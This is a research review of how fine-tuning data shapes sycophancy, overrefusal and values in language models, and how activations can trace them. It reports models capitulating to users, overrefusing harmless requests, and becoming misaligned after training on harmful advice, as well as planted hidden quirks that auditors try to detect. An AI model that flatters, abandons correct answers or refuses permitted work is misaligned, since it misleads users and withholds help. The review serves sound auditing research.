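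In Tülu 3, the dataset with the fourth-highest sycophancy score is CoCoNot, which is meant to teach the model to push back against users, so the direction is probably measuring something other than sycophancy. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring examples often include named people and cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad", while low-scoring ones are drier. SmolLM3's top dataset contains summaries of friendly emails, with lines such as "Michael is pleased with the progress". The direction may partly represent a pleasant tone or text about people.

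Multiplying the score by the number of examples creates more problems. Yang and colleagues scored up to 400 examples from each fine-tuning dataset and averaged all the scores, so a small dataset counts as much as a large one. More importantly, examples don't all change the model equally, so a ratio of 43 to 1 may be a poor guide to what the model learned at each stage.

For preference data, the relevant measure is the difference between the two responses, and it points the other way. Chosen responses scored higher than rejected ones in all three families, by 0.020 to 0.025. If the direction does measure sycophancy, preference training was rewarding it. Yet at this stage only OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers more often, while SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 did so less often. Neither way of scoring the data predicts the test results well.

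Yang and colleagues didn't retrain any model without the suspected data, so these scores are only correlations. They built the direction from lettered answers to opinion questions, and it steered OLMo 3 only weakly. They also point out that stronger models wrote much of the SFT data, and that those models had themselves undergone preference training. A tendency to flatter could start in one company's preference data and reach another developer's model through SFT.

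The study also provides little evidence about human preferences. GPT-4o rated the pairs for Tülu 3, while OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 used pairs labelled by an LLM and pairs that favour a stronger model over a weaker one. As a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues scored Reddit replies that users had voted on. The more popular reply scored higher along the direction in only 52% to 53% of pairs, slightly above chance. But Reddit users were judging replies to somebody else's post, whereas chatbot users rate answers to their own messages. The results don't show whether users' ratings made GPT-4o more sycophantic, as OpenAI suspects.

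### When the writer of the chosen responses is more sycophantic

Blank and colleagues found nearly the opposite for OLMo 3: DPO made it far more likely to abandon correct answers. They trace most of the increase to the preference pairs written by two Qwen models. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen responses, gives in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones.

The mathematics of DPO suggests why this matters. If model *C* writes every chosen response and model *R* every rejected one, the labels reward whatever *C* is more likely to write than *R*. The reward that best explains such labels is

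$$
\ln\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)} \quad\text{which they approximate by}\quad \ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}
$$

where *p* is the probability each model assigns to a response and *s* is the rate at which each model gives way to users. For the two Qwen models, the ratio is 22.5 and its logarithm about 3.1. Reversing the labels changes the sign to −3.1. This matches the direction of the effect when Blank and colleagues trained on reversed labels, which nearly eliminated the behaviour.

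They then had nine models from three families write new responses to the same prompts, and trained 15 versions of OLMo 3 on different pairings. The logarithm accounted for 76% of the variation in how sycophantic the trained models became. Six other training methods that contrast two kinds of response raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised it less than half as much as DPO.

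The model became more sycophantic even though the pairs show few visible signs of favoring sycophancy. Only 4% of them contain conversations with several turns, and a text search found 11 examples in which a user corrects a fact. In none of those does the chosen response give up a correct answer. An LLM judge found that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones endorsed the user's stance. When only one response in a pair accepted a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

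Yang and colleagues' direction showed a small lean in this same dataset, where the judge found none. The activations may contain a faint signal that reading misses, or the chosen responses may be warmer or better written. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because Tülu 3's pairs have almost the same lean, yet its DPO stage made the model slightly less likely to abandon correct answers.

Tülu 3 also provides the cleanest test of how preference pairs affect sycophancy. Blank and colleagues started from its SFT checkpoint and kept the preference prompts, but had the two Qwen models write the responses. Sycophancy more than doubled, whereas it had fallen slightly with the official pairs. Preference training can therefore raise or lower sycophancy, depending on which models write the responses. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing models with similar rates of sycophancy, which a developer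 can check by testing the models, without scoring any examples.

### Deference and capitulation

Yao and colleagues argue that researchers disagree partly because they use "sycophancy" for two behaviours. One is deference, which means shifting towards an answer suggested in the prompt, as in "I think the answer is B", and the other is capitulation, which means giving up an answer after the user objects to it. They tested for both with multiple-choice questions on 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, including OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and the Llama 3.1 model that Tülu 3 starts from.

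They also separate how far a suggestion moves the model from how firmly the model held its answer. The gap is the model's lead for its own answer over the suggested one:

$$
\text{gap} = \ln p(\text{own answer}) - \ln p(\text{suggested answer})
$$

The push is the gap without the suggestion minus the gap with it. A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

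Suppose a pre-trained model gives its own answer a probability of 0.60 and the suggested answer 0.15. The gap in log probability is ln 4, about 1.4, so the model changes its answer if the suggestion reduces the gap by 1.5. After fine-tuning, the probabilities might be 0.96 and 0.01, a gap of about 4.6, and the model keeps its answer even if the suggestion reduces the gap by 3. Counting changed answers makes the fine-tuned model look less sycophantic, although the suggestion moved it twice as far.

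Something like this happens in real models. Fine-tuning increased the top answer's typical lead over the runner-up by a factor of two to twenty, while accuracy on most of the tests changed by only a few points. All the pre-trained models already shifted towards suggested answers and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues checked ten such comparisons on four datasets in each lineage, and the pre-trained and released models agreed on which suggestion was stronger in 196 of 200 cases.

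Merely mentioning an answer makes the model more likely to give it, so much of this deference may not involve the user at all. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't recommend B, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

Capitulation developed differently, becoming more common after fine-tuning. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pre-trained models mostly kept their answers, except for some loosely held ones. Every fine-tuned checkpoint gave way more often than its pre-trained model, however firmly the answer was held. Most released models abandoned over half of their loosely held answers, and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

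When the user named an alternative, the firmness of a model's answer often no longer affected whether the model changed it. The reply "I think the answer is B" changed 61% to 100% of the fine-tuned models' correct answers, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers, while Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up only about a quarter of its own. Developers can evidently produce a model that takes its certainty into account.

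All three studies tested what DPO did to capitulation, and they agree about its direction:

| Study | How the user objects | Tülu 3, from SFT to DPO | OLMo, from SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Names a wrong answer | 50.9% to 45.1% | 60.5% to 63.8% (OLMo 3) |
| Blank and colleagues | Names no alternative | Slight fall | 12% to 32% (OLMo 3) |
| Yao and colleagues | Names no alternative | Fall | Rise (OLMo 2) |

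Yang and colleagues found a much smaller rise in OLMo 3, probably because their objections were stronger. Blank and colleagues also tried objections that name a wrong answer, and every model gave in more often. When the SFT checkpoint already fails a test 60% of the time, DPO has less room to raise the failure rate.

### Why the studies disagree about pre-trained models

The pre-trained models abandoned 59% to 78% of their correct answers on SycEval, but Yao and colleagues found that pre-trained models largely kept theirs. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, which gave way 59% of the time on SycEval but no more than about 20% of the time when the user in Yao and colleagues' study merely objected.

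Differences between the tests could explain most of this. Every objection in SycEval includes a specific wrong answer, often with an invented justification or citation. Half the objections come before the question, so they test deference, which appears in pre-trained models in both studies. When Yao and colleagues had the user name an alternative after the model answered, Llama 3.1 gave up about half its answers, close to its SycEval score.

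The prompt format also matters. Pre-trained models have no chat template, so Yang and colleagues gave them a plain transcript ending with "Revised Answer:", which could lead a model trained to continue text to change its answer. Yao and colleagues instead prompted the pre-trained models with the chat template of their fine-tuned versions and asked for a letter.

The disagreement isn't completely resolved. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Rifo Genadi and colleagues in which pre-trained models with three to four billion weights gave way to a bare objection about half the time. Yao and colleagues' own result also comes from only three pre-trained models, because OLMo 2 stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

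Capitulation is a better target than deference for an audit of fine-tuning data. SFT or DPO data may strengthen deference, but deleting that data won't remove the deference learned in pre-training. However, Blank and colleagues' experiments suggest that the signal for capitulation may be spread across most of the pairs.

### One sycophancy direction or several?

If there are several kinds of sycophancy, searching with a single direction may find data for only one of them. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) examined this in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. They wrote conversations in which a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion. The assistant corrects the claim or stays neutral on the opinion, and the user pushes back. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B then each wrote the next reply, which GPT-5 labelled as sycophantic or not.

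They trained a probe on each kind of conversation and tested it on both. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Model | Trained on facts, tested on facts | Trained on facts, tested on opinions | Trained on opinions, tested on opinions | Trained on opinions, tested on facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

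In Gemma, a probe trained on either factual or opinion sycophancy detects both. In Llama, a probe trained on factual sycophancy detects opinion sycophancy little better than chance. The factual and opinion directions built from averages show the same pattern, with a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. The difference also affects behaviour, since steering Llama with the opinion direction changed its rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while steering with the factual direction changed it by only 19.

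Baez and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the two sets of conversations could explain part of the gap. Two models are also too few to show which pattern is typical. Still, an auditor can't assume that one direction covers both kinds. Daniel Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) had already found separate directions for sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. This is consistent with the finding that the physics flattery a Llama model learned through DPO barely registered on general sycophancy tests.

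The result bears on Yang and colleagues' scores for Tülu 3, which starts from the pre-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. They built their direction from opinion questions. If factual and opinion sycophancy are as separate in Tülu 3 as in Llama's chat model, the direction will be little help in finding the data that teaches Tülu 3 to abandon facts. That would explain why chosen responses scored higher than rejected ones even though DPO reduced capitulation. DPO raised Tülu 3's score by 7.2 points on the opinion test, whose questions resemble those used to build the direction.

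Fixes need separate measurements for the same reason. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalized long answers during reinforcement learning. The model's answers got shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

### How much safety data is too much?

Overrefusal has a more obvious source, the safety data that developers add to training. This data pairs harmful requests with refusals or other safe responses, and the model may learn to refuse any request that resembles a harmful one. Federico Bianchi and colleagues tested the effect of adding safety data in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), they found that when refusals made up about 5% of the data, that was often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. Overrefusal increased beyond roughly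 2,000 safety examples.

Researchers have since built more benchmarks for overrefusal, and some developers now add harmless requests that merely look dangerous, with helpful responses. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of data in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 and a Qwen3.5 model on three existing datasets, using either all the examples or a random 2,400, and on a new dataset of their own called LIS. TRIDENT-Edge and TRIDENT-Core contain only safety data, while WildJailbreak and LIS also include harmless look-alikes. The table averages the results over several benchmarks:

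| Training data | Examples | Llama: harmless requests refused | Llama: unsafe responses | Qwen: harmless requests refused | Qwen: unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge | 2,400 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 35.4% | 5.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 49.2% | 2.0% | 40.4% | 2.8% |
| TRIDENT-Core | 2,400 | 47.8% | 3.1% | 35.3% | 4.2% |
| TRIDENT-Core | 26,000 | 50.7% | 2.5% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| WildJailbreak | 2,400 | 36.8% | 17.7% | 33.2% | 10.2% |
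| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 28.5% | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% |
| LIS | 2,400 | 27.7% | 4.4% | 15.9% | 9.7% |

Using about eight to eleven times as much TRIDENT data changed overrefusal by no more than five percentage points, and in one case reduced it. This doesn't contradict Bianchi and colleagues, because even the small samples exceed 2,000 examples, and most of the increase in overrefusal may happen before that point. With WildJailbreak, more data reduced overrefusal in both models, presumably because the additional data included more harmless requests.

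The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. After training on all of WildJailbreak, Llama refused only 6.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest but 48.7% of those in FalseReject, a harder test, so a developer who checked only XSTest would think the problem was solved.

Adding safety data doesn't always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data in a fine-tuning set of school mathematics problems. Increasing the share of examples from BeaverTails, a large public safety dataset, made models less safe, which the paper attributes to noisy examples. With another dataset, Aegis, a few examples made models much safer, but adding more sometimes undid part of the gain. Safer models also generally refused more of XSTest's safe prompts.

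### What kind of safety data causes overrefusal?

Training a model to refuse requests on one subject can make it refuse requests on others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. With one way of generating the refusals, the model refused 85% of such requests, up from 9%, and its rate of unsafe responses on broader tests fell from 26% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%. Most of those prompts have nothing to do with politics, so searching the training data for their subjects would not have found the cause.

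The wording of the responses also matters. A safe response often contains a refusal, such as "I can't help with that", followed by a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on refusals alone, rationales alone, or both. Training on rationales alone led to fewer false refusals than either alternative with safety datasets of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 examples. Because a rationale is specific to the request, training on rationales alone may give the model less opportunity to learn a refusal that fits almost any request.

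An experiment by Li, Yu and colleagues offers some evidence that activations can help choose better safety data. They ran prompts through a sparse autoencoder and treated a feature as safety-related if it fired more often on safety prompts than on ordinary instructions. They then selected 1,200 harmful prompts one by one, at each step taking the prompt that added the most new safety-related features per word. These prompts make up half of LIS. For the other half, a language model rewrote prompts until a safety filter flagged them as dangerous but a stronger model still classified them as harmless.

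When the researchers instead had an LLM pick the safety-related features from their descriptions, overrefusal rose from 27.7% to 39.1% in Llama and from 15.9% to 18.8% in Qwen. So how the features are picked affects overrefusal even when the dataset stays the same size. But the researchers built a new dataset and didn't identify which examples in an existing one make a model refuse too much.

### Has anyone traced overrefusal through activations?

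No published study seems to have used activations to locate the training examples behind overrefusal and then confirmed the result by retraining without them. Rosser and Lee came close when they removed and restored the data that taught a model to refuse, but they measured refusals of harmful requests. An example may teach appropriate refusals, excessive ones, or both.

The directions needed for such a study exist. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) defines one for appropriate refusal and another for overrefusal:

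$$
\begin{aligned}
r &= \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}} - \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}}\\
v &= \mu_{\text{harmless, refused}} - \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}}
\end{aligned}
$$

Each μ is the average activation for one group of requests. Subtracting *v* from *r* leaves the difference between the averages for refused harmful requests and refused harmless ones. An auditor who ranks data with *r* alone could therefore flag examples because they concern something harmful, including those that teach the model to refuse correctly. Ranking with *v* should be better at finding examples that make the model too ready to refuse, although *v* will also contain whatever distinguishes the harmless requests that the model refuses from those it answers, such as alarming vocabulary.

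A convincing test would remove the examples ranked highest by *v*, retrain, and measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately. If both fell equally, the ranking would have found refusal data in general. Tülu 3 would suit this test because its safety data is public and researchers can repeat its fine-tuning.

Most current work tries to prevent overrefusal without identifying the training examples that cause it. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) alters the weight updates to limit how much they increase refusals of harmless prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines the data more directly by extracting "refusal triggers" from the harmful requests in a training set. These triggers are cues that the model learns to associate with refusing. In the model's activations, the harmless requests it refuses lie closer to these triggers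 than the harmless requests it answers.

That paper reduces overrefusal by adding harmless examples that contain the same triggers. Adding 248 of them balanced safety and overrefusal better than adding about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Overrefusal may therefore be partly due to missing examples, which ranking the existing ones can't reveal.

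## Should the data be read through the model before or after fine-tuning?

An auditor who wants to rank training examples should usually run them through the checkpoint from before fine-tuning. The auditor can also use that checkpoint to predict the effects of fine-tuning before anyone trains on the data. The fine-tuned checkpoint contains what the model learned, including things nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't show which examples were responsible.

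The auditor has to choose both which model writes the responses and which model computes the activations. Three comparisons are common:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{preference pair:}\quad & a_{\text{before}}(x, y_c) - a_{\text{before}}(x, y_r)\\
\text{behaviour change:}\quad & a_{\text{before}}(x, y_{\text{after}}) - a_{\text{before}}(x, y_{\text{before}})\\
\text{activation shift:}\quad & a_{\text{after}}(x, y) - a_{\text{before}}(x, y)
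\end{aligned}
$$

Here *a* is the average activation in the earlier or later model, and *y*_before and *y*_after are the two models' own responses. The first comparison needs only the earlier model. The second, which Goodfire used on OLMo 2, compares one model's activations on two texts, and the third compares both models' activations on the same text.

The model before fine-tuning is useful for reading the data because the first training steps depend on its weights, and because the fine-tuned model may have already learned the patterns in the data. Suppose that on a flattery direction, the original model's own response has a projection of 1 and the training response has a projection of 4, a projection difference of 3. If training succeeds, the model's own responses will also have a projection of 4. The projection difference computed with the fine-tuned model is then 0, so the examples that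 changed the model most look harmless. But the original model is less useful for predicting the effects of later examples, because they act on weights that earlier examples have changed.

### Predicting how a model's values will change

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) is the most direct test of prediction. It ranked 265 values, such as "playfulness & humor" and "mental health sensitivity", at each stage of Olmo 3 7B's training, using 43,960 queries that each posed an implicit choice between two values. For every query, Claude 4 Opus wrote 14 sample responses, ranging from strongly opposing to strongly favouring each value. An LLM judge used these to score Olmo's answer from 0 to 6 on each value, and the value with the higher score won.

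A Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank chess players, turns these contests into a score *s* for each value:

$$
P(v \text{ beats } w) = \sigma(s_v - s_w)
$$

A value that scores 1.1 higher than another should win about three in four comparisons between them. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, an earlier study that used the same approach, added a term for questions whose wording favours one side.

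The ranking changed most during the Instruct model's SFT and during DPO. It changed less during the Think model's SFT, which comes first, and least during reinforcement learning, perhaps because Olmo's final stage rewards only answers that a program can check. SFT raised values such as "trauma responsiveness", and DPO lowered them again while raising others, such as "luxury" and "goal orientation". This fits Bhalla and colleagues' finding that DPO on the same data weakened the model's refusals.

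The researchers then tried to predict such changes using only the dataset and the earlier checkpoint. They represented each training example as a vector *u* and each value as a vector *v*, built from the sample responses, and averaged the projections:

$$
\text{predicted change in } v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i \cdot v
$$

They tried three kinds of vector for the examples:

- **Gradients:** the direction in which the activations at a layer would have to move to lower the training loss on that example.
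- **Activations:** the chosen-minus-rejected difference for DPO, and the difference from the model's own response for SFT.
- **Text embeddings:** differences between vectors from a separate OpenAI model that represents the meaning of a text. This method ignores the model being trained.

A single prediction means little, because the value vectors may share a component that almost any dataset would match. If three values score 5.2, 5.0 and 4.6, the prediction is only that the first will gain most relative to the others. The researchers therefore compared the predicted and actual orders of all the changes using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

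Most of the correlations were positive. Activations gave the most consistent results and worked better for DPO, while text embeddings worked better for SFT. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a shorter account of the project by Sun, Conmy and Engels, reported a correlation of 0.741 for Olmo 3's DPO stage. The longer study calls its overall results "somewhat inconclusive", and the methods failed on both of Olmo 3's SFT stages.

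The predictions also failed on HH-Harmless, a public set of preference pairs about harmful requests. Its chosen responses are safer than its rejected ones, which led to the prediction that DPO would make Olmo safer. Olmo became less safe, and the researchers attribute this to the chosen responses being much less safe than those Olmo would have written. The chosen-minus-rejected score leaves out the model's own response, so it can get the direction of a change wrong even though it matches the form of the DPO loss.

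### What a reader of the text would miss

Text embeddings take less compute than activations and are nearly as informative on ordinary chat data, so the evidence for using a model's internals comes mostly from narrow datasets. Fine-tuning Olmo on one of these, a set of faulty code, lowered some safety-related values. Embeddings couldn't predict this because the prompts are ordinary programming tasks, but predictions from activations correlated moderately with the actual changes. Olmo's activations on faulty code apparently share something with its activations on unsafe answers that the embedding model didn't pick up.

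Three datasets that cause emergent misalignment gave a similar result. They contain bad advice about finance, medicine and extreme sports, and the researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on them. In the two dimensions that best separate the value vectors, all three datasets pointed in nearly the same direction, and the three trained models ended up with similar rankings. However, the method predicted only the order of the changes, not how openly misaligned the models would be.

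Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested a related kind of prediction on a larger scale. They used DPO and SFT to train four Olmo and Qwen models on one value at a time, for 49 values, and measured how far each run moved the model towards each of 66 values. A model that followed a value in 60% of test scenarios before training and 80% afterwards scored 0.5, because it had closed half the gap to 100%. They also checked whether values with similar representations before training strengthened each other during training.

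The best activation-based methods reached a correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.05 for embeddings of the values' written descriptions. Embedding example responses also did much better than 0.05, so much of the advantage came from looking at behaviour. Even a perfect similarity measure could have reached only about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty may affect kindness more than the reverse.

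Liu and colleagues also found that different models represent the values similarly. The patterns of similarity between values had an average correlation of 0.84 across models and training set-ups. If representations are this similar across model families, they are probably similar across two checkpoints of one model too, so the choice of checkpoint may matter less for broad values than for a narrow trait.

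### How much of the prediction is just refusal?

Many of the 265 values are correlated with refusal. In the original test, for example, the sample response that most favours "intellectual property rights" may be a refusal to help copy something. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* gives each value a refusal score, which is the share of refusals among the sample responses that most favour it. Across 12 leading models, these scores often correlated strongly with the models' value rankings, positively for Claude models and negatively for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

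A method that detects only that a dataset discourages refusal could predict changes in hundreds of values. Sun and colleagues concluded that their correlation of 0.741 probably arose this way, since most of the change during DPO came from Olmo refusing less.

One way to check is to calculate the correlation that remains after accounting for refusal:

$$
r_{pa\cdot f} = \frac{r_{pa} - r_{pf}\, r_{af}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{pf}^2)(1 - r_{af}^2)}}
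$$

Here *p* stands for the predicted changes, *a* for the actual changes and *f* for the refusal scores. Suppose the predicted and actual changes each had a correlation of −0.8 with refusal. Controlling for refusal would reduce a correlation of 0.74 between them to (0.74 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.28.

The researchers instead wrote a new version of the test, with queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't refuse and sample responses without refusals. Value changes on this version still correlated with the original refusal scores, though less strongly, so scoring refusals as values doesn't fully explain the confound. A model that becomes less cautious about harmful requests apparently also becomes less cautious in answers that don't involve refusal.

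Some evidence suggests that the predictions capture more than refusal. In some cases they matched the actual changes better than the refusal scores did, and the refusal scores alone can't be used to predict whether refusal will rise or fall. But keeping only the few strongest dimensions of the value vectors sometimes improved the predictions slightly. One of these dimensions runs from safe to unsafe values and another from emotion to logic. A forecast for 265 values may therefore contain only two or three independent predictions.

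Refusal is also the behaviour that filtering changed most reliably in the retraining experiments. Success in predicting or removing refusal is weak evidence that the same method will work for sycophancy or political lean.

### Why did the opposing examples lose?

After DPO, Olmo 3 sometimes validated a user's psychotic beliefs. The researchers scored the preference data with Goodfire's method. The highest-scoring pair rewarded compliance over refusal, as expected, and the lowest-scoring pair rewarded the opposite. Some pair will always rank highest, so finding a plausible example there doesn't explain why the model followed it rather than the lowest-scoring pair. The user's message may have been more similar to the highest-scoring pair, or the dataset as a whole may have taught the model to go along with users.

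Averaging over the whole dataset at least counts the opposing examples. To test whether the average matters, the researchers split datasets into a half that agreed with the overall change in values and a half that opposed it:

| Training data | Effect on Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint |
|---|---|
| All of WildChat (SFT) | Safer |
| The safer half of WildChat | Safer still, with half the data |
| All of HH-Helpful (DPO) | Less safe |
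| The less safe half of HH-Helpful | Even less safe |

WildChat is a public collection of chatbot conversations, and HH-Helpful is a companion to HH-Harmless. The opposing examples had evidently been limiting the change, even though they were outweighed.

Training on only the opposing half didn't shift the model as far in the other direction, and the changes were harder to predict. The average projection therefore misses something about how strongly or consistently the examples affect the model. The model's existing tendencies also matter. When the researchers trained Olmo on 16,000 of its preference pairs with the labels reversed, it became more inclined to refuse, and the change was larger and more predictable than with the original labels. Reversing the labels doesn't change the size of any difference vector, so the score can't explain why the effect was larger. The SFT checkpoint already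 tended towards caution, and data that reinforced this tendency had more effect than data that opposed it.

Using 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions, but this doesn't show that the values were spread throughout the data, as the researchers infer, because a sample can estimate an average well even when few examples contribute to it. Suppose 5% of 260,000 pairs have a projection of 10 and the rest have 0. The average is 0.5, and a 1% sample of 2,600 pairs would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.04. Sampling therefore reduces the compute needed for a forecast, but finding the responsible 5% still requires scoring every pair.

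### Comparing activations before and after training

An activation shift shows what training did to the model, and computing one doesn't require the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through models before and after fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they averaged the shift separately for each of the first five tokens. They then interpreted the averages in two ways:

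1. They inserted the shift into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, and looked at which words it predicted.
2. They added the shift to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated requests. This exaggerates what fine-tuning changed.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, the first method produced words such as "stocks" and "invest", although the web text wasn't about finance. With the second method, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with advice on doubling one's returns. Another model had acquired a preference for cats from a different model's number sequences, an example of subliminal learning. Its shift produced "cat" and "kitty", which nobody could have found by reading the numbers.

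The researchers gave these activation results to an agent based on GPT-5 and had it guess what each of 33 models had been trained on. With five test prompts, it identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift comes from overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can lower its loss by representing every text as slightly about baking. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along the shift with the corresponding part from the model before fine-tuning. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested. Loss on ordinary text fell in two of them, so in those two the shift had improved predictions on the fine-tuning data but worsened them on ordinary text.

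This explanation suggests the method would work poorly in an audit of Olmo or Tülu, whose fine-tuning data covers hundreds of subjects. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the target subject weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of unrelated and target documents, the agent could no longer reliably name even the broad subject. Ordinary chat fine-tuning left little or no trace. The method is therefore best suited to finding a narrow dataset used on its own, especially late in training.

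Other ways of comparing checkpoints have similar gaps. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that the two models give to each next token, and detects hidden training aims better than an earlier method. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) turns shifts in activations into descriptions, and recovered the secret word that most of its test models had learned to hide. But some words, such as "book" and "song", appeared in the descriptions whatever the model had learned, so a description means little without others from different fine-tuned models to compare it with. The paper leaves broad or unknown training aims to future work.

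### From a changed feature back to the data

A before-and-after comparison also picks up harmless changes. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice will differ from the original partly because its training included more medical text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell which features of a fine-tuned model come from the fine-tuning. A researcher can retrain a sparse autoencoder in steps, changing the data and the model separately, to see which change altered a feature.

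Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used a simpler control in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned two copies of each of four models, one on subtly harmful advice and one on good advice about the same subject, and compared the two copies. Whatever both had learned about medicine, law or security largely cancelled out. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of unrelated questions, compared with less than 1% for the copies trained on good advice.

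The next two steps are to select the features that differ most and then steer with each to see whether it causes the behaviour, as in OpenAI's work on the same problem (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025). Vetter and colleagues took the 200 features that had risen most for each subject and picked about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested a harmful persona, sarcasm or manipulation. Steering with about a fifth of these made a well-behaved model misaligned. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature that fires on attempts to unlock an "evil" mode raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning.

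The size of a feature's change did not predict its effect on behaviour, and random features from the same top 200 had almost no effect on it. An auditor who stopped after the first step would mostly see harmless differences in formatting and sentence structure.

The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 of the harmful features. The documents came from Olmo 3's pre-training data because the companies behind the four models haven't released theirs. The top results included stories about villains, accounts of domination and control, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning a model on a feature's top 1,000 documents strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases, so the ranking had found relevant text.

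But fine-tuning on the human-written documents didn't produce coherent misalignment, even after the researchers turned them into answers to matching prompts. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also answered incoherently a third of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new prompts and responses based on the same documents, the rate reached 10.4%, with far fewer incoherent answers. Pairs based on random documents reached only 4.0% in the same model. Both the subject matter and the form of the data contributed, but the ranking measured only subject matter. The experiment also doesn't show that such documents created the features in pre-training. Testing that would require repeating pre-training without them, which the researchers didn't have the resources to do.

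An auditor of fine-tuning data can match activation shifts directly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning shifts activations in overlapping directions on training and test prompts. Rosser and Lee's shift-based ranking relies on such an overlap. But in their test with risky financial advice, the ranking left more misalignment than a simple probe did, so using both checkpoints doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

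### Are artificially trained test models too easy?

Most evidence that researchers can read a trait from a model's internals comes from model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a trait. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether the way a model is trained to have a trait affects how easily others can find it. They trained small OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models, with about one billion weights each, to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. The ICML version of the paper covers 54 such models, and a revised version covers 61.

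The researchers used seven training techniques. Six add a separate stage at the end, using one of three methods: DPO, SFT on conversations that show the quirk, or SFT on documents that describe it. Each method has one version with only quirk-related data and another that mixes in an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh technique, the researchers inserted the quirk into OLMo 2's own preference data and repeated the normal DPO stage. The altered pairs made up less than 2.5% of the data, so this technique is the closest to how a real value-laden subset would act.

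A quirk that shows up more often is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until nearly all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. They then tried several methods on the models, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

The quirks still differed widely in how easily they could be read. The technique that left the most readable quirk depended on the quirk, the base model and the method of reading, but the quirks in OLMo 2's normal DPO stage were consistently among the hardest to find with oracles and steering. Submarine quirks were also harder to read when they came from synthetic data than when they came from existing data. Shuffling the order of the training data had little effect, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences.

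Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide a quirk. In eight comparisons using oracles on OLMo 2, the quirk became harder to find in two, easier in two and stayed about as hard in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' result, and the two studies differ in their models, quirks and training methods. A diverse dataset may be only one of the things that weaken a trace.

Copying a quirk from one model to another made it harder to detect. Szablewski and colleagues had models with quirks write responses, then trained clean models from the other family on those responses. Oracles identified the quirk in 16% of attempts with these student models, compared with 41% for models that had learned it directly. When the teacher had learned its quirk through a separate DPO stage, the figure was 6%. They suggest this is because students learn from ordinary-looking responses, which lack the unnatural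 style of data written to plant a quirk.

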